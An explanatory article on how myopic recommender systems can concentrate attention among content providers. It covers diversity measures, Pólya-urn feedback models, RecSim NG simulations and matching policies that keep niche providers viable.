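# Rich-get-richer dynamics in recommender systems: how serving each user's best match today can shrink content diversity over time

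## What is a myopic recommender, and how is content diversity measured?

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items to show each user of an online platform from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. Streaming services use recommenders to fill the home page, shops use them to suggest products, and social networks use them to order the feed. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), recommendations accounted for about 80 per cent of the 97 billion hours that Netflix subscribers watched in the first half of 2026, though the percentage comes from a 2015 article.

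The same choices also divide attention among providers, the people and firms that supply the items. A provider that attracts attention early may add items, which attracts more attention, while others cut back or leave. Users with unusual tastes can then lose the content that suited them. Whether this happens depends on how the recommender ranks items, the goal of the ranking, and how providers respond.

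### Scoring and ranking

Most current systems represent each user and each item as a vector, a list of numbers that places it at a point in a shared space. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, trace the approach to matrix factorisation, a technique that became dominant during the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings that ran in the late 2000s. Many earlier systems had looked for users with similar histories and suggested whatever those neighbours had liked. Matrix factorisation instead learns a vector p for each user and a vector q for each item from the record of past interactions. Each vector typically holds 20 to 100 numbers. The predicted match between user u and item i, or affinity, is the dot product of the two:

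s(u, i) = p_u · q_i

A user might have the vector (0.9, 0.2), where the first number measures a taste for comedy and the second a taste for horror. For this user, a film at (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, a film at (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.55, and one at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.27. In real systems, the dimensions come from training rather than from anyone assigning them meanings, and many have no obvious name.

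The system then displays the k highest-scoring candidates, called a slate. With k = 2, the user above gets the films that scored 0.74 and 0.55. The now standard "two-tower" design uses one neural network to encode users and another to encode items, but it usually compares them by a dot product, partly because computers can quickly search millions of vectors for the best matches. More complex ranking models often reorder the shortlist afterwards.

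Sorting items by score can make exposure, meaning how often users are shown a provider's items, far more unequal than the scores themselves. If films from two providers score 0.74 and 0.73 and the page has room for one, only the first is shown, even though the user would be about equally happy with either. De Pasquale and colleagues measure exposure by adding up a provider's appearances across all users, with more weight for positions that users are more likely to look at.

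### Myopic and long-run policies

A recommendation policy is a rule that maps what the platform knows to what it shows. The policy is myopic, or greedy, if it always serves the items with the highest score now and ignores what that choice does to later periods. Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, define it for a platform that answers each query q with one provider c. If r(q, c) is the immediate reward to the user, the myopic policy picks

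c* = argmax over c of r(q, c)

A long-run policy maximises a total over many periods, and it has to allow for the way today's recommendations change tomorrow's conditions. De Pasquale and colleagues write the general problem as choosing a policy β to maximise

Σ_t γ^t · U(v_t, β(v_t)), where v_(t+1) = f(v_t, β(v_t))

Here v_t is the state of the platform in period t, for instance which users and providers are still active. U is the value from that period, f describes how recommendations change the state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 0 leaves only the current period, which is the myopic case.

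Suppose one way of matching users to providers yields 10 units of value today but gives one provider so little engagement that it quits, which limits tomorrow's value to 6 units. Another way yields 9 units on both days. A myopic policy chooses the first because it yields more today, and ends with a total of 16 units instead of 18. If the provider would have stayed anyway, the myopic choice loses no value.

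A recommender can be myopic even if its predictions are accurate. Mladenov and colleagues assume that the platform knows every user's and provider's vector exactly, and their myopic policy can still lead to a poor long-run outcome. Real recommenders also make errors, such as popularity bias, the tendency to show popular items more often than tastes justify, but correcting these errors would not make a greedy policy account for the future. Using a score that predicts long-term outcomes for users does not help providers much either. According to Aridor and colleagues, Netflix ranks by signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings because they stand in for long-term subscriber retention. Such a score can predict whether subscribers will stay without accounting for how recommendations affect the future supply of content.

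Greedy ranking is the basic method in the field. Researchers have proposed reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the longer-term results of its actions, but De Pasquale and colleagues describe such methods as largely experimental. Long-term results arrive late, and the data on them are sparse.

### Engagement, utility and welfare

Platforms observe engagement, such as clicks, views, purchases and time spent. User utility is the value a person gets from the recommendations, and user welfare is the sum or average of utility across users over a stated period. Mladenov and colleagues make utility a function of the whole sequence of rewards a user receives, so a tenth good match can add less than the first. They add utilities over users to get welfare in each period, then take the long-run average. They also assume that, over long horizons, a platform maximises engagement by maximising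 utility. This assumption makes the model tractable but is open to challenge.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl, and the host infers that the guest loves chips and refills it. That inference would have been fine for salad, but the guest may have wanted the host to take the chips away.

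Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective one. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more; once it is done, further items bring it no value. There is also a probability p that an item hooks the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item regardless. Each item is worth v on average while the reflective self is interested, and each takes time worth W. For a user who chooses to visit, it follows that

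expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

With v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0, sessions last 5 items and yield a utility of 2.5. The platform can change its content in two ways that both lengthen sessions to 6 items, and so produce the same engagement figure. If the content becomes more worthwhile to continue with (q rises to 5/6), utility rises to 3. If it becomes more compulsive (p rises to 0.5), utility falls to 1.5. If p rises further to 0.75, sessions reach 8 items but utility becomes negative, and a user who foresees this stops coming at all. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

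Some field evidence supports a gap between engagement and utility, though the gap is not large for all content. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 study of 806 Twitter users. The study collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed, and asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users at large, and a survey answer is only a proxy for utility,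 so the result supports a mismatch for political tweets but provides little evidence about other content.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a Netflix study, estimates how much viewing the recommender generates but makes no precise claim about consumer welfare. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) goes beyond clicks by separating an item's lasting value from its instant appeal. It proves that, in its model, a locally greedy strategy maximises the lasting value that users consume. So how far ahead a policy plans does not determine whether it pursues the right objective.

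### Cumulative advantage

The idea that early success breeds later success is much older than recommenders. In 1968 the sociologist Robert K. Merton, drawing on work with Harriet Zuckerman, described how eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have much are given more.

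Preferential attachment is a related mathematical process in which new units are more likely to go to holders that already have more. In the simplest version, the probability is proportional to what each holder has, so if one provider has 30 views and another has 10, the next view goes to the first with probability 3/4. Udny Yule analysed such a process in 1925 to explain why a few genera of plants contain so many species. Derek de Solla Price applied it to scientific citations in 1976, and Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert applied it to links on the web in 1999. When new holders keep arriving, the process produces a few very large holders and many small ones, even if no holder is better than any other.

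Neither idea applies to recommenders unchanged. In preferential attachment, small holders keep what they have, but a provider that gets too little engagement may leave. That is closer to the other half of the verse, in which the poor lose even the little they had. A myopic recommender also ranks by match, with no explicit reward for size. Size helps a provider only if something connects it to the score. For example, a larger catalogue may be more likely to contain the best match, or the model may have learned more about items with more data.

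### Measures of diversity

The simplest measure of diversity is the number of active providers. Analysts have to define "active", which can mean either still on the platform or shown to at least one user. *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) uses the fraction of suppliers that appear at least a set number of times in users' lists, so a single impression isn't enough to count. The equivalent measure for items is coverage, the share of the catalogue that gets any exposure.

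Counting the distinct items a system recommends doesn't measure how evenly it recommends them. *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity* (2017) points out that a system that recommends one item repeatedly and every other item once gets the same count as one that recommends all items equally. With many more users than items, almost any system can score well. For this reason, *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) pairs coverage with a measure of concentration.

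The usual choice is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. In the form given in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), one sorts the n exposures from smallest to largest, x_1 to x_n, and computes

G = Σ_j (2j − n − 1) · x_j / (n · Σ_j x_j)

Zero means equal exposure, and values near 1 mean that almost everything goes to one item or provider.

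The effective number of providers is 1 divided by the sum of squared shares:

N = 1 / Σ_j s_j²

This measure gives the number of equal-sized providers that would produce the same concentration. The sum in the denominator is the chance that two randomly drawn impressions come from the same provider. Ecologists call this sum the Simpson index, and economists call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Aridor and colleagues compute it for individual titles on Netflix.

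Four providers with 25 per cent each have a Gini of 0 and an effective number of 4. If one grows to 70 per cent while the others shrink to 10 each, the Gini rises to (−3 × 10 − 1 × 10 + 1 × 10 + 3 × 70) / (4 × 100) = 0.45. The squared shares sum to 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, so the effective number falls to about 1.9, although all four providers remain. In the table's next steps, two small providers leave and the third picks up their audience, and finally it leaves as well.

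| Shares (per cent) | Active providers | Gini, all four counted | Gini, active only | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| 70, 30, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

A Gini coefficient computed only over surviving providers is seriously misleading when studying loss of diversity, because it improves as providers disappear and gives a monopoly a perfect score. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) avoids the equivalent problem for items by including those with zero exposure.

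The effective number has its own weakness, because small shares hardly affect it. With providers at 50, 49 and 1 per cent of the audience, it is 2.04. If the smallest quits and the other two split its audience evenly, it falls only to 2.00, though the few users who depended on that provider may have lost everything they came for. The plain count shows this loss more clearly, falling from 3 to 2.

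All these figures treat providers as equally different from one another, so a hundred channels making the same video would look diverse. Measuring diversity across topics helps with this problem. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (2022) compares two lists of ten items that each cover three subtopics, one split 8, 1, 1 and the other 4, 3, 3. The chance that two different items from the same list share a subtopic is 0.62 for the first list and 0.27 for the second.

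### One user's variety and the platform's

Individual diversity is the variety within one person's recommendations or consumption. Aggregate diversity is the spread over items or providers when all users are pooled. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that neither implies the other. An example with two users and two items shows why. At first, Ann plays only item A, ten times, and Ben plays only item B, ten times. Each user has an effective number of 1, while the platform has 2. Then a recommender leads both to play A eight times and B twice. Each user's effective number rises to about 1.5, but the platform's falls to the same value because the provider of B now gets four plays instead of ten.

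Individual diversity can also fall while aggregate diversity rises. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment on 852,937 Spotify users who had never streamed a podcast there. Some got personalised podcast suggestions, and the rest got podcasts popular in their demographic group. Personalisation raised streams per user by 28.90 per cent. Individual diversity was 11.51 per cent lower in the personalised group, and aggregate diversity was 5.96 per cent higher. The individual figure is not a clean causal estimate, because it covers only people who streamed a podcast and personalisation changed who those people were. Both figures measure diversity across podcast categories rather than providers.

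Conclusions about diversity also depend on whether a study compares groups of users with each other or tracks each group over time. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening with users who followed recommendations at different rates. In the music data, users who followed recommendations more often ended with more evenly spread listening than those who followed them less. But month by month, individual diversity fell in every simulated population, at a similar pace regardless of how often users followed recommendations, so it is unclear how much of the fall the recommender caused.

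## How does early attention turn into a larger catalogue?

Under a myopic recommender, a provider's early lead can grow if attention today leads to a larger catalogue, and so to better matches later. The white paper for *RecSim NG* (2021), Google Research's software for simulating recommenders with their users and providers, includes a small model of this loop. The model leaves out most other reasons attention might concentrate. Users' interests never change, the recommender observes them directly, and providers stick to their subjects. Apart from chance, only the number of items each provider makes changes from one period to the next.

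### One period of the model

Each user has a vector representing their interests, and each provider has one representing its expertise. A provider's items are scattered around its vector, so a jazz video provider makes mostly jazz, with some items closer to blues and some closer to funk. The recommender shows each user a slate of the available items with the highest affinity for that user. The user picks one and gets utility equal to its affinity plus random noise.

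The model then counts how often users chose each provider's items, and adds the count to a running total in which older choices weigh less. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, such a total is

E_t = δ · E_(t−1) + (choices in period t)

If δ is 0.9, a choice from ten periods ago counts for about a third as much as one made now. Providers with a higher total make more items in the next period, and the loop starts again.

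Extra items help a provider because the recommender serves each user the best match, and the best of many draws tends to beat the best of a few. Suppose one user's affinities for a provider's items follow a bell curve. The best of 5 items then lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the provider's mean, the best of 10 lies 1.54 above, and the best of 20 lies 1.87 above. Each doubling adds a little less than the one before. A user whose interests fit one provider far better than any other will stay there regardless, so the users who switch are those for whom two providers were about equally good.

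*Demonstrating Principled Uncertainty Modeling for Recommender Ecosystems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) describes a related version that makes the position of niche users more explicit. Providers near the centre of the topic space are mainstream, and each user belongs to a community around one provider. Communities are presumably meant to be smaller the further they are from the centre. The paper's wording has the reverse, but that would make the outlying topics the popular ones. A provider with little engagement becomes likely to offer fewer items, so niche providers in effect drop out and their users fall back on mainstream content that they like less.

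### What the simulation found

The white paper's simulation had 2,000 users and 80 providers, with 400 items available in each period, or five per provider on average. The researchers ran it 40 times, for 300 periods each. Cumulative user utility was 130.77 under the myopic policy. A second policy boosted the scores of items from providers with low engagement, up to a cap L. With L at 1.2, utility rose 23 per cent to 161.34. With larger boosts, it fell again.

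Boosting a film above a user's best match gives that user a worse recommendation today but may bring a benefit later. If two films score 0.74 and 0.73 for a user, a boost just large enough to reverse their order lowers the match score of the top recommendation by 0.01 and gives the second film's provider a reason to keep producing. A boost large enough to lift a film that scored 0.27 to the top lowers the match score by 0.47. The cap rules out the swaps with the largest drops, which is probably why a moderate boost did better than a large one.

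Read literally, the white paper describes a boost that gives more help to providers with more engagement, which would speed up the loop. According to Mladenov and Hsu (2021), in *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG*, the policy is instead intended to promote under-served providers, to counteract the concentration of items around mainstream ones. They describe the boost as a simple heuristic for demonstrating the software, and refer readers who want a policy that explicitly maximises long-term utility to the 2020 work on social welfare by Mladenov, Creager and colleagues.

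The white paper and the online tutorials omit the discount factor, the variances, the slate size and the function that converts past engagement into a number of items. RecSim's introductory tutorial (2021) uses a counter, the Fibonacci sequence and the Game of Life to teach the software. Its second tutorial fits a model of user satisfaction and has no providers that respond to engagement. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to start from Google Research's separate demonstration script for the ecosystem model.

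The simulation therefore shows that the loop can harm users, since another policy did better in the same setting. It is weak evidence about the size of the harm on any real platform. Mladenov and Hsu call the model "very simplified", and the 23 per cent depends on settings they chose rather than estimated. The most important missing setting is the function linking engagement to output, because its shape can determine whether an early lead grows, persists or fades.

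### Two providers and one exponent

A simple illustration, which does not describe any real platform, shows why. Two equally good providers have n1 and n2 items. Users rank all the items independently, and the rankings have nothing to do with who made what. Every item is then equally likely to be a given user's favourite, so provider 1 supplies the top item with probability

n1 / (n1 + n2)

With 55 items against 45, provider 1 gets 55 per cent of the engagement on average. Now let each provider's next catalogue be proportional to its engagement raised to a power a. If provider 1 has a share x of the items today, and the audience is large enough for chance to average out, its share in the next period is

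x' = x^a / (x^a + (1 − x)^a)

The exponent a measures how strongly providers respond to engagement. If engagement doubles, output rises by 41 per cent at a = 0.5, doubles at a = 1 and quadruples at a = 2. The table shows what happens to a provider that starts with 55 per cent of the items.

| Exponent a | Start | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 52.5 | 51.3 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
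| 1 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 1.1 | 55 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 55 | 59.9 | 69.1 | 83.3 | 96.1 |

If provider 1 has r times as many items as its rival, it has r^a times as many in the next period, then r^(a²), and so on. With any a above 1, a lead eventually becomes a near-monopoly, but the speed varies a great deal. Going from 55 to 90 per cent takes four periods at a = 2 and about 25 at a = 1.1. A smaller initial lead only delays the outcome. At a = 2, a provider that starts at 51 per cent passes 90 per cent in the sixth period.

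The exponent a also affects newcomers. De Pasquale and colleagues warn that rich-get-richer effects make it harder for new creators to gain attention. Suppose a newcomer has 1 item and the incumbent has 99, so the newcomer gets 1 per cent of the engagement. The newcomer's share of the next catalogue is about 9 per cent at a = 0.5, still 1 per cent at a = 1, and about 0.01 per cent at a = 2.

### What mathematicians have proved about such loops

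The illustration belongs to a family of models called Pólya urns, in which balls land in bins with a probability that depends on how many balls each bin already holds. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, interpret the balls as customers who arrive one at a time and the bins as competing firms. A firm with k customers attracts the next one with probability proportional to F(k). One firm eventually gets every new customer if, and only if, the infinite sum

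1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + …

is finite for at least one firm. The proof imagines that each firm gains customers on its own separate clock, and that a firm with k customers waits 1/F(k) on average for the next. If F(k) = k², the waiting times add up to a finite total, so a firm can gain infinitely many customers in finite time. Whichever firm gets there first leaves its rivals with the customers they had at that moment. If F(k) = k, the sum has no limit and no firm ever finishes. For powers of k, the dividing line is therefore an exponent of 1, as in the illustration. Below it, equal firms end up with equal shares whatever their starting positions. At exactly 1, the shares settle at a random split.

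Real providers don't choose their output after every view. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (Sidorova, 2018) is closer to a platform that works in periods, because many users choose at once and independently. Its formula for the probability of each choice is the same as the formula for x' above, and the threshold is again an exponent of 1. Above that, one bin ends up with all but a negligible share of the balls, under mild conditions on how many arrive each period. Choices in this model are added to all earlier ones, which slows the process without changing its direction. Discounting the earlier choices still leaves some of this slowing effect. With a = 2 and δ = 0.9, a provider with 55 per cent of the discounted engagement total gets 60 per cent of this period's choices, but its share of the total rises only to 55.5 per cent.

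When the exponent is above 1, which of two equal providers wins depends mostly on the first few periods. Gottfried and Grosskinsky review a result showing that, with an exponent of 2, a provider that leads by 10,041 choices to 9,959 (50.2 per cent of the total) has about an 84 per cent chance of becoming the monopolist. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, shows that a provider with a clear majority after many choices will most likely never fall much below that share again.

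The neutral case at a = 1 holds only if the providers are exactly equal. Suppose that each of provider 1's items is 10 per cent more likely to be a user's favourite than each of its rival's. Provider 1 then settles at about 55 per cent of engagement at a = 0.5, and at about 72 per cent at a = 0.9. At a = 1, its odds grow by 10 per cent every period until it has almost everything. A moderately strong supply response therefore exaggerates differences in quality. A very strong response, such as a = 2, can override them, because the better provider wins only if it starts with more than about 45 per cent of the catalogue. Otherwise, the worse one takes over.

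*A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023) observes that real markets are usually less monopolized than these models predict, often with more than one very large firm. One explanation is that the exponent does not stay above 1 at every size.

### What shape might the response take?

A constant exponent is a simplifying assumption, and Gottfried and Grosskinsky warn that feedback functions can barely be measured in real systems. There is reason to expect some providers to respond weakly and others strongly.

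*Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems* offers an example of a weak response.

In this 2021 simulation study, a provider's satisfaction depends on all the feedback it has accumulated, and the number of new items it makes is proportional to the latest increase in satisfaction. If satisfaction is the logarithm of accumulated feedback, each additional view adds less satisfaction for established providers. Suppose one provider with 1,000 past views gets 100 more, while another with 100 past views gets 10 more. Satisfaction rises by the logarithm of 1.1 in both cases, so both make the same number of new items, and the smaller provider catches up relative to the larger one. This would fit a creator who works alone and has limited time.

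Fixed costs have the opposite effect. Suppose two providers share 200 choices per period, and each needs 50 to cover its costs and makes items in proportion to the choices it gets beyond those 50. A provider with 55 per cent of the catalogue gets 110 choices and its rival gets 90. After costs, they have 60 and 40 left, so the leader's next share of the catalogue is 60 per cent. Its share then rises to 70 and 90 per cent, after which the rival gets only 20 choices and stops producing. With 20,000 choices to share and the same costs, the first step would move the leader from 55 to only 55.03 per cent. Output responds sharply to changes in attention for providers near the break-even point and almost proportionally for large ones, so a platform can have stable large providers alongside volatile small ones.

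The illustration makes engagement proportional to the number of items, which exaggerates the advantage of size if a provider's items resemble each other. If they are all identical, a hundred items attract no more users than one. Suppose engagement grows with catalogue size to the power b, and catalogue size grows with engagement to the power a. A provider's lead then grows if a × b is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. With a = 1.2 and b = 0.7, the product is 0.84, so the lead fades. Items that cluster around a provider's expertise, as in RecSim NG, could therefore limit concentration even if providers respond strongly to engagement.

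### How chance removes providers

At a = 1, expected shares stay the same, but actual shares still move because a finite number of users make the choices. Suppose that U users each choose one item per period, and that the next catalogue depends only on those choices. The number who choose provider 1 follows a binomial distribution, so its next share has a variance of x(1 − x)/U. Let H be the chance that two randomly drawn choices went to different providers, which is one minus the sum of squared shares. Its expected value in the next period is

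H' = (1 − 1/U) · H

Chance alone therefore removes diversity at a rate of 1/U per period, for any number of equal providers. From an even split, a random move in either direction makes the shares less equal, and a provider that reaches zero can't return because it has no items left. Eventually only one provider remains, and each provider's chance of being the survivor equals its current share. Biologists call the same process genetic drift, in which a gene variant can take over a small population without being better than the others.

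The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of users, U. H halves in about 0.69 × U periods, which is 35 periods for 50 users and 693,000 for a million. If providers adjust their catalogues weekly, that is about eight months for 50 users and 13,000 years for a million.

Chance has much less effect when providers respond to past choices as well as current ones. If they respond to a discounted running total, the rate of loss falls to about (1 − δ)²/U, which at δ = 0.9 is a hundredth of the rate without memory. If past choices never lose weight, Sidorova proves that neither of two bins ever shrinks to a negligible share at an exponent of 1. Each new batch of choices is a smaller part of the total than the last, so the shares settle before either provider disappears.

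The discount factor missing from the RecSim NG white paper therefore matters. With 80 equal providers, 2,000 interchangeable users, 300 periods and a = 1, chance alone would reduce the effective number of providers to about 7 without memory, but only to about 72 with δ = 0.9. The simulation's users have different interests, so neither figure is a reconstruction of its results. But with an average of only 25 users per provider, luck could account for some of the concentration. A platform with far more users per provider would see less concentration from luck.

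U also has to count independent choices rather than people. Sidorova contrasts her model with an older one in which all the new balls in a period land in the same bin. This makes the variance far larger and can produce dominance even at an exponent of 1. A front page that shows everyone the same item brings a platform closer to the older model, because a million users who follow it behave somewhat like one user. Personalised recommendations make choices more independent, but they also divide the audience into smaller groups.

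### Small audiences inside large platforms

For a niche, the relevant U is the number of people who share the interest, however many users the platform has. If a million users are split into 20,000 niches of 50 people each, providers in each niche compete for 50 choices per period. Without memory, each niche loses 2 per cent of its diversity per period, on average. This loss could go unnoticed in the platform's overall figures for a long time, because 20,000 surviving providers still look diverse even if every niche has gone from several providers to one.

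Losing one of several similar providers doesn't necessarily hurt users. In the two-provider illustration, even a monopoly leaves users no worse off as long as the total number of items stays the same, because each item is equally likely to suit them regardless of who made it. In RecSim NG, users lose utility because the providers differ. When a jazz provider cuts its output and a pop provider expands, the catalogue can stay at 400 items while the jazz listeners' best match gets worse.

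Users in a niche with only one good provider are the most vulnerable. If that provider expects 50 choices per period, chance typically moves the number up or down by about 7, or 14 per cent. For a mainstream provider that expects a million choices, the variation is about 0.1 per cent. After a bad period, the niche provider makes fewer items, its best match for each user gets slightly worse, and users with a tolerable alternative start to switch. A good period can reverse this, unless engagement has fallen below the minimum the provider needs to stay on the platform.

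## What happens to niche users when their providers leave?

Mladenov and colleagues use a simple exit rule to model how providers leave and how this affects their users. Time is divided into epochs, which might be weeks or months. Each provider c has a viability threshold ν_c, the minimum engagement it needs in an epoch, and leaves permanently if it falls short. The threshold might reflect the cost of making videos, or the attention a hobbyist needs to stay motivated.

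In this model, unlike in RecSim NG, a provider makes the same content whether it gets just enough attention to stay or ten times as much, so all the harm comes from providers leaving. This makes it easy to trace who loses and by how much.

### Six users and three providers

The model's simplest example places users and providers along a line. A match is worth 2 minus the distance between user and provider, or nothing if they are more than 2 apart. Providers A, B and C sit at 0, 2 and 4, and each needs two users per period. Users 3 and 5 are each almost halfway between two providers, and e is a small number that makes one provider slightly better for them than the other.

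| User | Position | Myopic, first period | Myopic, later periods | With two users redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | A, worth 2 each | A, worth 2 each | A, worth 2 each |
| 3 | 1 − e | A, worth 1 + e | A, worth 1 + e | B, worth 1 − e |
| 4 | 2 | B, worth 2 | B, worth 2 | B, worth 2 |
| 5 | 3 − e | B, worth 1 + e | B, worth 1 + e | C, worth 1 − e |
| 6 | 4 | C, worth 2 | B, worth 0 | C, worth 2 |
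| Total | | 10 + 2e | 8 + 2e | 10 − 2e |

The myopic policy sends three users to A, two to B and one to C. C leaves after the first period, and user 6, who matched perfectly with C, is sent to B, which is worth nothing to them. The total value to users falls from 10 + 2e to 8 + 2e and stays there.

The platform can prevent this by sending user 5 to C. That leaves B one user short, so user 3 has to move from A to B. Each provider then has exactly two users, and the total is 10 − 2e in every period. If e is 0.1, the myopic policy yields 10.2 in the first period and 8.2 in each later one, while the other matching yields 9.8 in every period. After two periods, the other matching is ahead by 19.6 to 18.4. Users 3 and 5 each lose 0.2 per period, and user 6 keeps a match worth 2.

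The total depends on which users the platform redirects. Sending user 3 straight to C would also save all three providers, but C is worth nothing to user 3, so the total would be only 9 + e. In simulations by Mladenov and colleagues, a policy that picked providers at random, with better matches more likely, did worse than the myopic policy.

### One user's loss for nine users' gain

In a second example, reaching the best total requires a larger sacrifice. Provider A needs two users and has three who prefer it. Provider B needs ten and has nine, each of whom gets only e from it. Under the myopic policy, B leaves, the nine users get nothing, and the total is 5 + 4e. If the platform moves user 3 from A to B, B stays and the total rises to 5 + 5e. The nine users gain e each, and user 3 loses 8e. If e is 0.1, each of the nine goes from 0 to 0.1, while user 3 drops from 1.4 to 0.6.

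Mladenov and colleagues measure such losses by regret, the gap between the utility a user gets and what they would get under a policy designed for them alone. Saving B raises total welfare by e, but it also raises the greatest regret from e to 8e. A platform that objects to this increase in regret can subtract λ times the greatest regret from its objective, where λ sets how much weight the worst-off user gets. With e at 0.1, saving B is then worthwhile only if λ is below 1/7.

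### Choosing which providers to keep

On a larger platform, finding the best matching is an optimisation problem. Let n(q) be the number of queries of type q per epoch, r(q, c) the value of answering one with provider c, and x(q, c) the fraction of them that go to c. The variable y_c is 1 if the platform keeps provider c and 0 if it does not. In the simplest case, where a user's utility is the sum of their rewards, the platform chooses x and y to

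maximise Σ_q Σ_c n(q) · x(q, c) · r(q, c)

subject to

Σ_c x(q, c) = 1 for every q

x(q, c) ≤ y_c for every q and c

Σ_q n(q) · x(q, c) ≥ ν_c · y_c for every c

y_c = 0 or 1 for every c

Every query gets an answer, only the providers the platform keeps get queries, and each of them gets at least its threshold. The objective is total value to users, so the platform supports a provider only if doing so raises that total. In an example from De Pasquale and colleagues, guaranteeing everyone a minimum exposure instead keeps a niche creator on the platform, but also one whose content no group prefers.

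The platform only needs to solve the problem for one epoch. The model assumes that the same number of queries of each type arrives in every epoch, so a matching that meets the thresholds once will always meet them. A policy could earn more at first by using providers that it is about to lose, but this temporary gain does not change the long-run average.

Choosing which providers to keep is hard. For any given set, the best matching is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly, but 50 providers can form about 10^15 different sets. In *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems*, Ben-Porat and Torkan (2023) show that a version of the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Their proof uses exact cover, the problem of deciding whether some groups can be picked from a list so that every person is in exactly one of them.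 If each provider appeals to only one group of users and can survive only by serving that whole group, then everyone can get a good match only if the groups can be picked in this way.

Approximate solutions are easier to find. A greedy method, which adds providers one at a time, can guarantee at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the best possible welfare because each addition helps less as the set grows.

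Mladenov and colleagues mainly use a faster method. They relax the problem into a linear programme by letting y_c take any value between 0 and 1. A provider at 0.5 needs only half its threshold, but it can receive at most half of the queries of any type. They then round each y_c to 0 or 1. In preliminary tests, this gave users about as much welfare as the greedy method. The resulting policy is easy to run because the platform only has to show provider c with probability x(q, c) when a query of type q arrives.

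### Results on simulated platforms

Mladenov and colleagues compared the two policies on artificial data with 50 providers, about 4,500 users and a threshold of 80 users per epoch. In one version of the data, all topics were about equally popular, while in the skewed version, topics near the centre had many users and outlying topics had a few users with narrow interests. Welfare is the negative of the distance between users and their matches, so the best possible score is 0.

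| Topics | Policy | Viable providers | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Myopic | 43.8 | −2.41 |
| Even | Matching | 48.0 | −1.23 |
| Skewed | Myopic | 34.4 | −5.68 |
| Skewed | Matching | 42.0 | −3.40 |

The myopic policy did much worse with skewed topics, where niche providers started with smaller audiences. Matching kept about half of the providers that the myopic policy lost, and closed 40 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. It still lost eight providers, although there were enough users to keep all 50. Either keeping those eight would have hurt other users too much, or rounding failed to produce a better set.

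These averages come from five runs of ten epochs each, and they depend heavily on the threshold. With an average of about 90 users per provider and a threshold of 80, even a slightly unpopular provider was at risk of leaving. A threshold of 20 would have put far fewer providers at risk and left less for matching to improve.

Two further simulations based users' tastes on real data. One used film ratings from MovieLens, a research dataset, and treated each film as a provider. The other used a 2010 record of who followed whom on Twitter and treated popular accounts as providers. In both, matching kept more providers and gave users higher average utility than the myopic policy.

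The exits in these simulations were hypothetical, and the settings made many of them unavoidable. The MovieLens simulation had 250 providers that each needed 10 users per epoch, but only 1,000 users with one recommendation each, so no policy could have kept more than 100 providers. In the Twitter simulation, 566 users could support at most 56 of the 300 providers. The results are therefore evidence about which providers to keep when most must leave, but little evidence about how many would leave a real platform.

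### Who pays for the subsidy?

Matching improved the overall distribution of utility but lowered utility for some of the best-served users. This fits the six-user example, where user 3 loses a slightly better match with the most popular provider.

Keeping a small provider viable can also take users from a popular one. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) describes a case in which one creator has five users, another has three, and each needs four to stay. Moving one user who is nearly indifferent between them saves the second creator, but the first loses a fifth of its audience. An objective that counts only user welfare ignores that loss.

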